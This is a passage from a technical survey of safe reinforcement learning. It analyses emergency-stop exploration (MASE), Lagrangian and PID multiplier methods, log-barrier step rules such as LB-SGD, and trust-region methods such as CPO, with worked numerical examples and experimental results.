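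MASE's final reward was lower than that of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. On their conference poster, Wachi and colleagues call it "slightly worse" and explain that emergency stops prevent exploration. In the paper, they add that the error bars are sometimes quite conservative.

The stops were frequent:

| Task | All 500 episodes | First 400 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 154 (31%) | 130 (33%) | 24 (24%) |
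| CarGoal1 | 397 (79%) | 351 (88%) | 46 (46%) |

Even at the end of training, the car made an emergency stop in nearly half its episodes. The weak penalty may be one reason, although wide error bars would also cause frequent stops. The exact rate per episode is uncertain because the table describes these as episodes, but 500 is also the number of training epochs, each with 10,000 steps.

The absence of violations is weaker evidence for the error bars than it looks. The error bars have no effect until the remaining budget falls below 1, which takes at least 20 unsafe steps. A robot with no cost estimates could also keep every episode within the limit by stopping as soon as its budget fell below 1. The estimates let MASE continue beyond that point, and the experiments test them only there.

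The theorem for Gaussian processes doesn't cover these estimates either. Wachi and colleagues used a deep Gaussian process, an approximate model with several layers, but the theorem applies to exact Gaussian processes. It also requires the cost function to have a finite kernel norm. Safety Gym's cost function doesn't have one under the smooth kernel they chose, because the cost jumps abruptly.

The most informative comparison is with Sun and colleagues' early termination. Its learning curves for reward and average safety were similar to MASE's, but it exceeded the limit in most episodes. Each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so if the episode ends immediately after a violation, the total exceeds the limit by at most 1. Stopping beforehand therefore avoids roughly one unsafe step per episode in this benchmark. That step matters if the limit marks a real boundary, such as an empty battery,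 but much less if 20 was simply a convenient number. The similar curves also suggest that much of MASE's advantage over the other methods comes from cutting episodes short.

### Grid worlds with changing thresholds

A second experiment compared MASE with SNO-MDP on 100 randomly generated 20 by 20 grid worlds. SNO-MDP is an earlier algorithm by Wachi and Yanan Sui for problems with a fixed step threshold. Wachi and colleagues scaled the rewards so that SNO-MDP's reward was 1.

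| Threshold | SNO-MDP reward | SNO-MDP violations | MASE reward | MASE violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Varying | 1.0 | 87 | 2.4 | 0 |

The two algorithms behave identically when the threshold is fixed, but when it varied, SNO-MDP broke the constraint in 87 of the 100 worlds and MASE in none. SNO-MDP has no way to respond to a changing threshold, so the result mainly confirms that varying thresholds need an algorithm that takes them into account. A harder test would have been to run SNO-MDP with the lowest threshold that could occur. SNO-MDP should then have stayed safe, and the difference in reward would have shown how much MASE gains by adapting.

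### The cost of an emergency stop

Wendl and colleagues object that an emergency stop amounts to stopping time. This was literally true in the Safety Gym experiments, where the simulator ended the episode and started a new one when no action was certified. A real emergency stop has to prevent any further harm immediately and return the agent to its starting state. A fast car cannot meet the first requirement. A Mars rover usually can, by standing still, but nobody is there to carry it back to the lander.

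Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural for safety-critical applications, where calling for human help is usually better than risking a violation. They also call it a major limitation, because human intervention is expensive and often impractical in hazardous or remote places, such as other planets, whose exploration is one of the paper's motivating examples. As future work, they suggest that the agent learn a reset policy that takes it back to the start. The agent would have to learn this policy safely too, which raises the original problem. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, instead switches to a cautious policy that the designer provides.

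*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024), a later paper by three of MASE's four authors, drops the emergency stop. It requires all remaining steps of an episode to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and regards guaranteeing safety with certainty as extremely difficult when the dynamics are random and unknown. In place of the stop, it assumes a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, under which the state changes only a little at each step. The more the agent's actions differ from that policy, the further the state may move, and the more cautiously the agent has to judge its future safety.

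Akifumi Wachi, the lead author of both papers, has since moved further from learning by exploration. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) write that safe exploration methods typically rely on strong assumptions, and that excessive caution often leads to poor performance. Their method first learns a policy from recorded data, without acting in the environment. During deployment it adjusts only two numbers, the total reward and the total safety cost that the policy should aim for. This leaves far less to explore, but the method limits the expected cost of an episode, whereas the GSE problem sets a limit at every step.

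## Multipliers and barriers in policy-gradient learning

MASE checks each action separately from the learner. Most policy-gradient methods instead put the constraint into the learner's objective and limit the expected cost of an episode, J_C(π) ≤ ξ. A multiplier is a penalty on cost that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. A barrier is a penalty that grows without bound as the policy's cost approaches the limit. Multipliers are simpler and far more common, but they usually correct the policy only after it has broken the limit. Barriers can keep every iterate within the limit, but they require many more samples.

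### An adjustable penalty

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a price per unit of safety cost. The agent maximises the Lagrangian

L(θ, λ) = J(π_θ) − λ(J_C(π_θ) − ξ).

Neither λ nor ξ depends on θ, so the gradient is ∇J − λ∇J_C. This is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward r − λg, and any policy-gradient algorithm can estimate it.

The multiplier moves the other way, to make L as small as possible. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − ξ), so a downhill step of size α adds α(J_C − ξ). With β as the step size for the policy, the two updates are

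θ ← θ + β(∇J − λ∇J_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − ξ)).

The maximum stops λ from becoming negative, since a negative λ would reward the agent for unsafe behaviour. In optimisation theory θ is the primal variable and λ the dual variable, so researchers call these methods primal-dual.

Suppose the limit is 20, the policy's cost is 60, and λ starts at 0 with α = 0.01. Each update adds 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 to λ. If λ has to reach 2 before the agent changes its behaviour, that takes five updates, and the agent collects the data for all five with a policy whose cost is three times the limit. A larger α shortens the delay but makes λ more sensitive to noise in the estimated cost.

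The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 18 algorithms that limit expected episode cost and learn by acting in the environment. Only DOPE, which learns a model of the environment, has a proof of safety during training. The versions of PPO and TRPO with multipliers have no proof of safety even after convergence.

### Zero duality gap

For any λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that a policy can reach. It is never below the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has J_C ≤ ξ and the penalty term can only add to its return. For the rover with a cost limit of 0.2,

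d(λ) = the maximum over p of { 7.29 + 1.71p − λ(p − 0.2) }.

At λ = 1 the direct route is best and d(λ) is 8.2. At λ = 3 the detour is best and d(λ) is 7.89. The lowest value of d(λ) is 7.63, at λ = 1.71. The best feasible policy has the same return, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero here.

Convex problems usually have no duality gap, but reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and any average of two policies' shares belongs to some third policy.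 If one policy has a cost of 10 and a return of 40, and another has a cost of 30 and a return of 60, then some policy has a cost of 20 and a return of 50. The best return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which is enough to make the gap zero.

The result depends on being able to choose any random policy. If the rover could only take the direct route always or never, its best feasible return would be 7.29, while the lowest d(λ) would still be 7.63. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the lowest d(λ) differs from the true optimum by at most

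(B_0 + λB) × e / (1 − γ)

where B_0 and B bound the reward and the cost of a step, e measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With B_0 = B = 1, λ = 2, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 3, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in common use are less flexible than this, because they typically output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance.

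The theorem also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must meet the constraint in the worst case over a range of possible environments. In its example, one transition probability is known only to lie between two values. The duality gap is positive when the two values differ and zero when they are equal. A designer who wants a safety constraint to hold despite an imperfect model therefore cannot rely on the theorem.

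### Errors that cancel

Even with no duality gap, knowing the optimal multiplier may not be enough to determine the optimal policy. As with a fixed penalty for sand, no value of λ makes p = 0.2 the rover's single best choice.

If the learner finds the best policy for the current λ before each update, the rover keeps switching between two routes. When λ is below 1.71, the rover always drives over the sand, which exceeds the cost limit by 0.8, so λ rises by 0.8α. When λ is above 1.71, it always takes the detour, and λ falls by 0.2α. In the long run, one iterate in five drives over the sand, at five times the limit. The average cost is exactly the limit, 0.2, but no iterate has that cost.

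Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods allow this, because they bound only the average violation over K iterates:

[ (J_C(π_1) − ξ) + … + (J_C(π_K) − ξ) ] / K ≤ ε.

If half the iterates have a cost of 35 and half a cost of 5, the average is 20. With a limit of 20, the excesses of +15 and −15 cancel, so the violation is zero by the theorem's measure.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that such switching can occur in a simple task. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and should spend as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its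 time in each place.

Here the multipliers act as bonuses for time at the sites. If both are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site permanently. If both equal 1, all policies score the same, including the optimal one, so the multipliers don't help find it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the multiplier updates over 1,000 rounds of ten steps. At the first site, the policy switched between always leaving and always staying. Neither behaviour alone meets the requirements, but the share of time at the site averaged one third. When they trained the policy with gradient steps, it also switched late. The multiplier passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy did not change until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

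Their remedy is to accept the switching. The agent learns a policy that takes λ as an extra input, and it keeps updating λ after training. They prove that the agent's long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one. This guarantee is much weaker than the almost-sure constraint in the GSE problem, which applies to each step. An agent can make up later for time missed at a site, but it cannot make up for hitting someone by driving carefully afterwards.

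Averaging all the policies also works in theory. But averaging neural networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, so the designer would have to store every iterate and pick one at random for each run.

### Oscillation and PID control

The multiplier also tends to overshoot. As the cost falls from 60 towards a limit of 20, λ keeps rising and peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The penalty is then too high, so the cost falls below the limit and λ starts to decline. Eventually the penalty is low enough for the agent to pursue reward again, but λ is still falling, and the penalty goes on to become too low.

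Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The standard update makes λ proportional to the sum of all past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which depends on the current excess, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is rising. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm calculates

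Δ = J_C − ξ

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The designer chooses the three coefficients. With K_P = K_D = 0 this is essentially the standard method.

Let K_P = 0.05 and K_I = K_D = 0.01, and suppose the cost jumps from 20 to 60 when the limit is 20. The proportional term is 2 and the other two are 0.4 each, so λ reaches 2.8 after one update, whereas integral control alone would need seven updates. When the cost returns to 20, the proportional term immediately drops to zero, which reduces the overshoot. The derivative term can raise λ while the cost is still below the limit if the cost is rising quickly.

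Stooke and colleagues also explain the improvement mathematically. In continuous time, the joint updates of θ and λ follow the equation of a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring, and the proportional term adds friction in the direction that changes the cost. They leave a rigorous analysis of the full controller to future work, so their explanation does not guarantee that any iterate is safe.

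They tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym. In the task where the four-legged Doggo robot presses buttons, the standard multiplier produced large swings in cost at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the proportional term damped them. A much larger K_I also removed the swings, but it reduced the return because the penalty jumped between extremes and the agent kept switching between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. The proportional term kept the penalty steadier, so the agent could improve its reward at every update.

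Stooke and colleagues measure safety during training by adding up the amount by which each iterate's cost exceeds the limit. They ignore iterates below the limit, so these cannot offset the ones above it. With a limit of 20, for example, iterates that alternate between costs of 35 and 5 have an average excess of 7.5 rather than 0. Adding the proportional term improved this measure in all four tasks they studied, over a wide range of K_I values up to about 0.1.

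The coefficients still depend on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best λ becomes ten times as large, and a controller with unchanged coefficients takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

### Constrained optimistic exploration

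The methods described so far discard each batch of episodes after using it. Off-policy methods reuse old experience, so they need less new data, which matters if collecting data is dangerous. But they rely on learned estimates of the cost return, and the learner tends to favour actions whose cost it has underestimated. Many off-policy methods also explore without regard to cost.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, address both problems with an algorithm called COX-Q. It uses a multiplier to train the policy but collects data with a slightly different exploration policy. In each state, COX-Q chooses the exploration policy as follows:

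1. Several neural networks estimate the future reward and cost of the available actions. Their disagreement indicates how uncertain the estimates are.
2. If the estimated cost is within the limit, the algorithm shifts the action towards higher optimistic reward. If not, it follows the gradient of reward minus λ times cost, after removing any part that would lower the reward or raise the cost.
3. It shortens the shift if the estimated cost would otherwise pass the limit. With a slack of 2 and a cost that rises by 4 per unit of shift, the action can move by at most 0.5.

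The algorithm also reduces the largest permitted shift when the costs in recently collected data are too high.

COX-Q was tested on four simulated robots that were allowed to exceed a speed limit in an average of 5 steps out of 1,000. For most of training, it kept the safety cost during data collection near or below that allowance. It was less successful in navigation tasks with scattered hazards. Early in training, the networks underestimated the cost and the agent exceeded its limit both while collecting data and in tests, though costs later fell below the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when unsafe events are rare, underestimating the cost is a bigger obstacle than the exploration rule.

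They also trained agents to drive in simulated traffic for 512,000 steps and tested each for 2,000 episodes. The table gives the number of test collisions, then the number of collisions and off-road exits during data collection. SACLag is an off-policy learner with a multiplier, CAL adds deliberately high cost estimates, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost incurred during data collection.

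| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID multiplier | 331 / 3,697 | 183 / 4,969 | 195 / 5,513 |
| SACLag | 194 / 1,570 | 33 / 1,755 | 55 / 1,965 |
| CAL | 186 / 1,544 | 23 / 739 | 36 / 1,675 |
| ORAC | 97 / 3,215 | 18 / 3,589 | 28 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 1,665 | 12 / 1,123 | 21 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC. It also drove at least as safely in tests, except for two more collisions when overtaking. ORAC had fewer collisions there partly because it drove too cautiously, running out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q never ran out of time. But CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios. The comparison is based on only one training run per method.

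None of these agents learned safely in absolute terms. The cost limit was 0.01 and each collision or off-road exit had a cost of 10, so without discounting the limit allows one such event per 1,000 episodes. At the intersection, COX-Q had 14 in 2,000 test episodes, seven times the allowed rate. Li and colleagues deliberately set the limit low enough that the agent would stay above it, so they could test how it explores while over the limit.

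### A penalty that grows near the limit

A log barrier needs no multiplier update. The agent maximises

B(θ) = J(π_θ) + η log(ξ − J_C(π_θ))

where η is a small positive constant. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack, ξ − J_C, approaches zero. Its derivative is −∇J_C/(ξ − J_C), so the gradient of the objective is

∇J − η∇J_C/(ξ − J_C).

The fraction η/(ξ − J_C) weights the cost gradient as λ does, but it depends on the current slack, ξ − J_C, rather than on past violations. With η = 1, the weight is 0.1 when the slack is 10, 1 when the slack is 1, and 2 when the slack is 0.5. The multiplier in the earlier example reached 2 only after five updates with an unsafe policy, whereas the barrier reaches that weight while the policy is still within the limit.

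The barrier also gives the rover a single best policy, so it has no incentive to switch between routes. The objective is 7.29 + 1.71p + η log(0.2 − p), which is highest at p = 0.2 − η/1.71. With η = 0.1, p is about 0.14 and the return is 7.53, compared with 7.63 at p = 0.2. The loss in return is exactly η, so a smaller η reduces it but brings the policy closer to the limit.

The barrier is sensitive to noise in the estimate of J_C. Suppose η = 1 and the estimate can be wrong by 0.4. At a slack of 10, the estimated weight lies between 0.096 and 0.104, but at a slack of 0.5 it lies between 1.1 and 10. Estimates therefore have to be most precise near the constraint limit, where mistakes matter most. The formula also doesn't stop an update of fixed length from carrying the policy past the barrier and violating the constraint.

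### Choosing a step that stays feasible

LB-SGD, short for log-barrier stochastic gradient descent, chooses the length of each update to prevent such a jump. Ilnura Usmanova and colleagues developed it for general optimisation problems, and Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. The agent runs a batch of episodes and calculates three numbers:

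- a, a lower confidence bound on the slack;
- b, an upper confidence bound on how fast the cost changes in the direction of the update;
- M, a bound on how sharply the cost can curve as θ changes.

The update may then move θ by at most

a / (2b + √(Ma)).

Over a step of length x, the cost can rise by at most bx + Mx²/2. At the maximum step length, this bound is at most a/2, which is half the slack. For a = 0.5, b = 2 and M = 2, the maximum step length is 0.1 and the cost rises by at most 0.21. LB-SGD also shortens the step where the barrier is sharply curved, so that the update improves the objective.

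With m constraints and T updates, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that every iterate is feasible with probability at least 1 − mTδ. For one constraint, 10,000 updates and an overall failure probability of 1 percent, δ must be one in a million. The safety proof requires that the starting policy has known slack, that small changes in θ change the action probabilities smoothly, and that near the limit there is always a direction in which all the costs close to their limits fall at a minimum rate. Without this last condition, the iterates could come so close to the limit that estimating the barrier's gradient would take a very large number of samples, because in their analysis halving the slack multiplies the required batch size by 16.

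Ni and Kamgarpour call this safe exploration, but the guarantee applies to each policy's expected cost. With η = 0.1, the rover's final policy still crosses the sand in about one in seven episodes. In the GSE problem, if the step threshold rules out sand, even one crossing is a violation. Setting ξ to zero would not help, because no starting policy could then have slack.

Finding a good policy requires two further assumptions that the safety proof does not use. One is Ni and Kamgarpour's form of Fisher non-degeneracy, which requires the non-zero eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix to stay above some positive constant. This matrix measures how strongly changes in θ affect the policy's choices. For the rover, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), it is the single number p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01. A nearly deterministic policy hardly responds to changes in θ,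 so it learns very slowly. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that common policies for discrete actions violate the condition as they become deterministic. The designer therefore has to keep some randomness in the policy, which is awkward when the safest behaviour is to choose the same action every time.

The remaining assumption is that the network can represent good enough policies. If it cannot, part of the loss in return persists no matter how much data the agent collects.

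In a small grid world, Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with two other methods: IPO, an earlier barrier method with a fixed step size, and RPG-PD, a primal-dual method. All three stayed within the limit, but IPO and RPG-PD did so only after their step sizes were tuned by hand. On a real machine, such tuning could cause violations. LB-SGD calculated its step sizes from the data and also needed fewer samples than RPG-PD.

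### The price of stronger guarantees

Ni and Kamgarpour compiled how many samples different algorithms need to come within ε of the best return. The table shows five of these counts, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Samples | Guarantee on expected cost | Samples when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | ε^−2 | average violation at most ε | × 4 |
| PD-ANPG | ε^−3 | average violation at most ε | × 8 |
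| C-NPG-PDA | ε^−4 | average violation zero | × 16 |
| LB-SGD | ε^−6 | every iterate feasible, with high probability | × 64 |
| RPG-PD | ε^−14 | last iterate feasible | × 16,384 |

NPG-PD, from 2020, is a primal-dual method that uses the natural policy gradient, a gradient corrected for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's choices. It needs few samples, but its guarantee is weak because the errors of different iterates can cancel. C-NPG-PDA uses a slightly stricter limit than the real one so that its average violation is zero, although individual policies can still violate the real limit. RPG-PD adds terms to the objective that damp the oscillations, which makes the final policy feasible but does not guarantee that earlier policies are.

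The exponents depend on each analysis's assumptions as well as on how hard its guarantee is to achieve. RPG-PD has a weaker guarantee about training than LB-SGD, yet its exponent is more than twice as large. The analyses cover different kinds of policy, and NPG-PD, PD-ANPG and RPG-PD assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, which lets an agent try dangerous actions without harm. PD-ANPG, from 2024, uses an accelerated natural policy gradient. It has a better exponent than C-NPG-PDA for the same class of policies, but it needs the simulator and allows an average violation of up to ε.

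The fairest comparison is between C-NPG-PDA and LB-SGD, which both learn without a simulator and make similar assumptions about the policy. C-NPG-PDA needs on the order of ε^−4 samples and LB-SGD ε^−6, so keeping every iterate safe takes ε^−2 times as many samples, or 100 times as many at ε = 0.1. Ni and Kamgarpour imprecisely describe this factor as "an additional" ε^−2 samples. They leave open whether any algorithm could keep every iterate safe with fewer samples than LB-SGD.

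These figures describe how the number of samples grows as ε shrinks, and an engineer cannot use them to work out how many episodes to plan for. LB-SGD's full bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−10−12m), where m is the number of constraints. With one constraint and γ = 0.99, this factor alone is 10^44.

### Lowering the multiplier from above

A multiplier can also keep every iterate safe if it starts high and comes down slowly. Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, present what they believe is the first primal-dual method with this property. In a convex problem with one constraint, the multipliers that lead to feasible solutions are exactly those at or above the best value, λ*, so their method approaches λ* from above. The standard method usually starts on the unsafe side, at λ = 0, and raises λ in response to constraint violations.

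The starting multiplier is the largest possible gain in return divided by the slack of a known safe policy. For a rover that starts with the detour, this is 1.71/0.2 = 8.55. The starting Lagrangian is then 7.29 + 8.55 × 0.2 = 9, and every policy that breaks the limit has a lower Lagrangian. A learner that never accepts a decrease in the Lagrangian therefore cannot break the limit.

Lowering λ gradually is safe only if the best policy also changes gradually. The rover's best policy jumps from the detour to the direct route at λ = 1.71. Usmanova and Levy handle such cases by adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting point. If the rover's objective also contains −p²/2, its best policy is p = 1.71 − λ for λ between 0.71 and 1.71, and λ* is 1.51.

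Their rule for each update is

λ ← λ − μ × slack/(8L²)

where μ measures how strongly the objective curves and L how fast the cost can change. Both are 1 in this example, so each update lowers λ by an eighth of the slack. Starting from λ = 1.71, the slack goes from 0.2 to 0.175 and then to about 0.153, and after 20 updates it is about 0.014. The rover approaches the limit without ever crossing it. Between updates of λ, the learner searches only within a small region around its current solution, where the bound L ensures that every point is feasible. With noisy measurements, the guarantee holds with high probability.

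The Lagrangian's gradient contains no division by the slack, so noise affects it less than it affects a barrier's gradient. For convex problems, Usmanova and Levy's method needs on the order of ε^−4 samples, compared with ε^−6 for LB-SGD. For strongly convex problems, where the objective always curves by at least a fixed amount, it needs ε^−2. Taking a smoothed maximum combines several constraints into one, but increases the number of samples by a further factor of 1/ε.

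Policy-gradient problems are generally not convex in θ, and without convexity the new method's advantage is much smaller. Its sample bound is ε^−6, compared with ε^−7 for LB-SGD. Both bounds guarantee only an approximate KKT point, where no small feasible change improves the objective noticeably, and such a policy may be far from the best one. Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis of LB-SGD also gives a bound of ε^−6, but it guarantees a return close to the best because it makes extra assumptions about the policy. The new method also requires the designer to know L and several similar constants in advance. If the true L is larger than the assumed one, the region the learner treats as safe may contain policies that break the limit.

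## Trust-region updates that limit the rise in cost

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts the cost of the next policy before the agent runs it, whereas a multiplier reacts to costs already incurred. Among updates whose predicted cost is within the limit, CPO looks for the one with the highest predicted return. These predictions are accurate only for small policy changes, so CPO searches within a trust region around the current policy. Achiam and colleagues presented it as the first general method for training neural-network policies with a guarantee about the cost of every iterate. At common settings, however, the guaranteed upper bound exceeds the highest cost the agent could incur.

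### Predicting the cost of a new policy

The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the current policy π afterwards, compared with following π from the start. It gives an exact formula for the difference in cost between π and a new policy π′:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states that π′ visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions that π′ takes there. The learner has no data on where π′ would go, so it can't calculate this average. CPO instead averages over the states that π visited. The recorded actions also came from π, so CPO weights each one by π′(a|s)/π(a|s). An action that is twice as likely under the new policy counts double. Adding J_C(π) gives an estimate of the new policy's cost, called the surrogate.

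Suppose a rover climbs a ridge with probability 0.1 and, once there, drives onto loose sand with probability 0.1, which incurs a cost of 1. With γ = 1, its expected cost is 0.01. A new policy raises both probabilities to 0.5, so its true expected cost is 0.25. The surrogate starts from the old cost of 0.01, adds 0.4 × 0.1 for climbing more often with the old behaviour on the ridge, and adds 0.1 × 0.4 for driving onto sand more often at the old rate of climbing, which gives 0.09. With a limit of 0.1, CPO would accept this policy if the trust region were large enough.

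The error is the product of the two changes, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so it shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller. CPO limits the size of the changes by requiring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states in the batch, to be at most Δ. With Δ = 0.01, both of the rover's probabilities can rise from 0.1 to about 0.145, and the surrogate's error is then only 0.002.

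### The local problem

For small steps, CPO treats return and cost as linear in the change x to the policy's parameters, and the KL divergence as quadratic. Each update solves

maximise ∇J · x subject to J_C(π) + ∇J_C · x ≤ ξ and ½ x · Hx ≤ Δ

where H is the Fisher information matrix. This problem is convex, and with one constraint it has an explicit solution. A network with thousands of parameters makes H too expensive to invert, so CPO approximates the products it needs by the conjugate gradient method.

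Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and Δ = 0.005, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. The reward gradient is (3, 4), the cost gradient is (0, 10) and the cost limit is 20.

| Current cost | Step | Predicted cost | Predicted change in return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.06, 0.08) | 15.8 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 19.5 | (0.087, 0.05) | 20 | +0.46 | 0.23 |
| 20.5 | (0.087, −0.05) | 20 | +0.06 | 0.57 |
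| 22 | (0, −0.1) | 21 | −0.40 | none |

At a cost of 15 the limit has no effect, and the agent takes the ordinary trust-region step. At 19.5 that step would raise the cost to 20.3, so CPO turns it towards the first parameter, which doesn't affect the cost. At 20.5 the policy is already infeasible, but a step within the trust region can still bring the predicted cost back to the limit. The multiplier in the last column plays the same role as λ in a primal-dual method, but CPO calculates it from scratch at every update, so it doesn't accumulate past violations and responds to new ones without delay.

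At 22 no permitted step reaches the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows:

x = −√( 2Δ / (∇J_C · H⁻¹∇J_C) ) × H⁻¹∇J_C

After either kind of step, CPO checks the proposed policy against the surrogate itself and the KL limit, because the linear and quadratic formulas are approximations. If the policy fails, CPO shortens the step and checks again, a procedure called backtracking. Tangri and Calliess, who reuse this procedure, multiply the step by 0.8 up to ten times. Backtracking requires no new episodes, but without them it can't detect an error in the surrogate.

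### How much excess the guarantee permits

Achiam and colleagues bound the surrogate's error in terms of ε_C, the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The argument goes as follows:

1. In each state, the total variation distance between the policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. If its average is D, the two policies' distributions over states differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ) in total.
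2. Each unit of difference changes the average cost advantage by at most ε_C. After the division by 1 − γ in the exact formula, the surrogate's error is at most 2γε_C D/(1 − γ)².
3. Pinsker's inequality limits D to the square root of half the average KL divergence, so D ≤ √(Δ/2).
4. The update keeps the surrogate at or below ξ.

Together these give

J_C(π′) ≤ ξ + √(2Δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)².

For Δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 = 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound, including one that is unsafe at every step. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which with the same ε_C gives an excess of 563 against a maximum of 200. The bound is somewhat informative for shorter horizons, such as γ = 0.9, where the excess is about 1.3 and the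 maximum is 10.

The value of 0.1 for ε_C is not especially pessimistic, because ε_C depends on the worst state, while the trust region limits only the average change across states. If the agent spends 1 percent of its time on a ledge, an average KL divergence of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1 there, which is enough to raise the probability of a dangerous action from 10 to 68 percent. The learner can't measure ε_C from a batch, since the batch may not include the worst state.

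Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that guarantees the true cost stays within the limit, by requiring the predicted cost plus the worst-case error to stay within it. With the values above and a slack of 0.5, an update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged could have a KL divergence of at most about 0.00000013, which makes each step about 280 times shorter than with Δ = 0.01. This calculation is somewhat too strict, because ε_C usually falls as steps get shorter, but Achiam and colleagues agreed that the steps would be too small and replaced the error term with a fixed trust region. The theory still gives good reason to expect CPO's violations to be small when its steps are small.

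Even the weak bound assumes that the learner knows the current cost and the advantages exactly. If a batch contains no unsafe episodes, CPO estimates both the cost and its gradient as zero, and the constraint has no effect on the update. The bound also doesn't apply after a recovery step, because such a step doesn't bring the surrogate within the limit. Tangri and Calliess show that a recovery step can raise the cost by the same worst-case error, so repeated recovery steps could in theory keep making the policy less safe.

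### CPO's original experiments

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earned reward for running round a circle but incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, which they didn't run with the humanoid, the robot earned a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it touched. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 bombs in a 15-step episode to 10 steps outside the strip. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of data.

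CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it before then. With the ant in the Circle task, this method stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its return. Fixed penalties did even worse. For the ant in the Circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

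These results make CPO look slightly better than it is. To leave room for error, Achiam and colleagues increased each step's cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon afterwards, and the main comparison shows this inflated cost for four of the five combinations. In a separate test without the addition, CPO still stayed nearly within the true limit, though less reliably. The method was also sensitive to how it estimated advantages. With the ant and the humanoid, estimates that gave full weight to distant costs made the cost gradient much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps until the researchers changed the setting.

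### C-TRPO, a trust region that shrinks near the limit

CPO's cost constraint does nothing until the trust region reaches the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute much of its tendency to overshoot to this, along with noisy cost estimates. Their method, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), changes how the learner measures distance, so that policies with costs close to the limit count as far away:

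distance = KL divergence + β × barrier term

The barrier term compares the slack of the new policy with that of the current one. If it is based on the logarithm, it equals

y/z − 1 − log(y/z)

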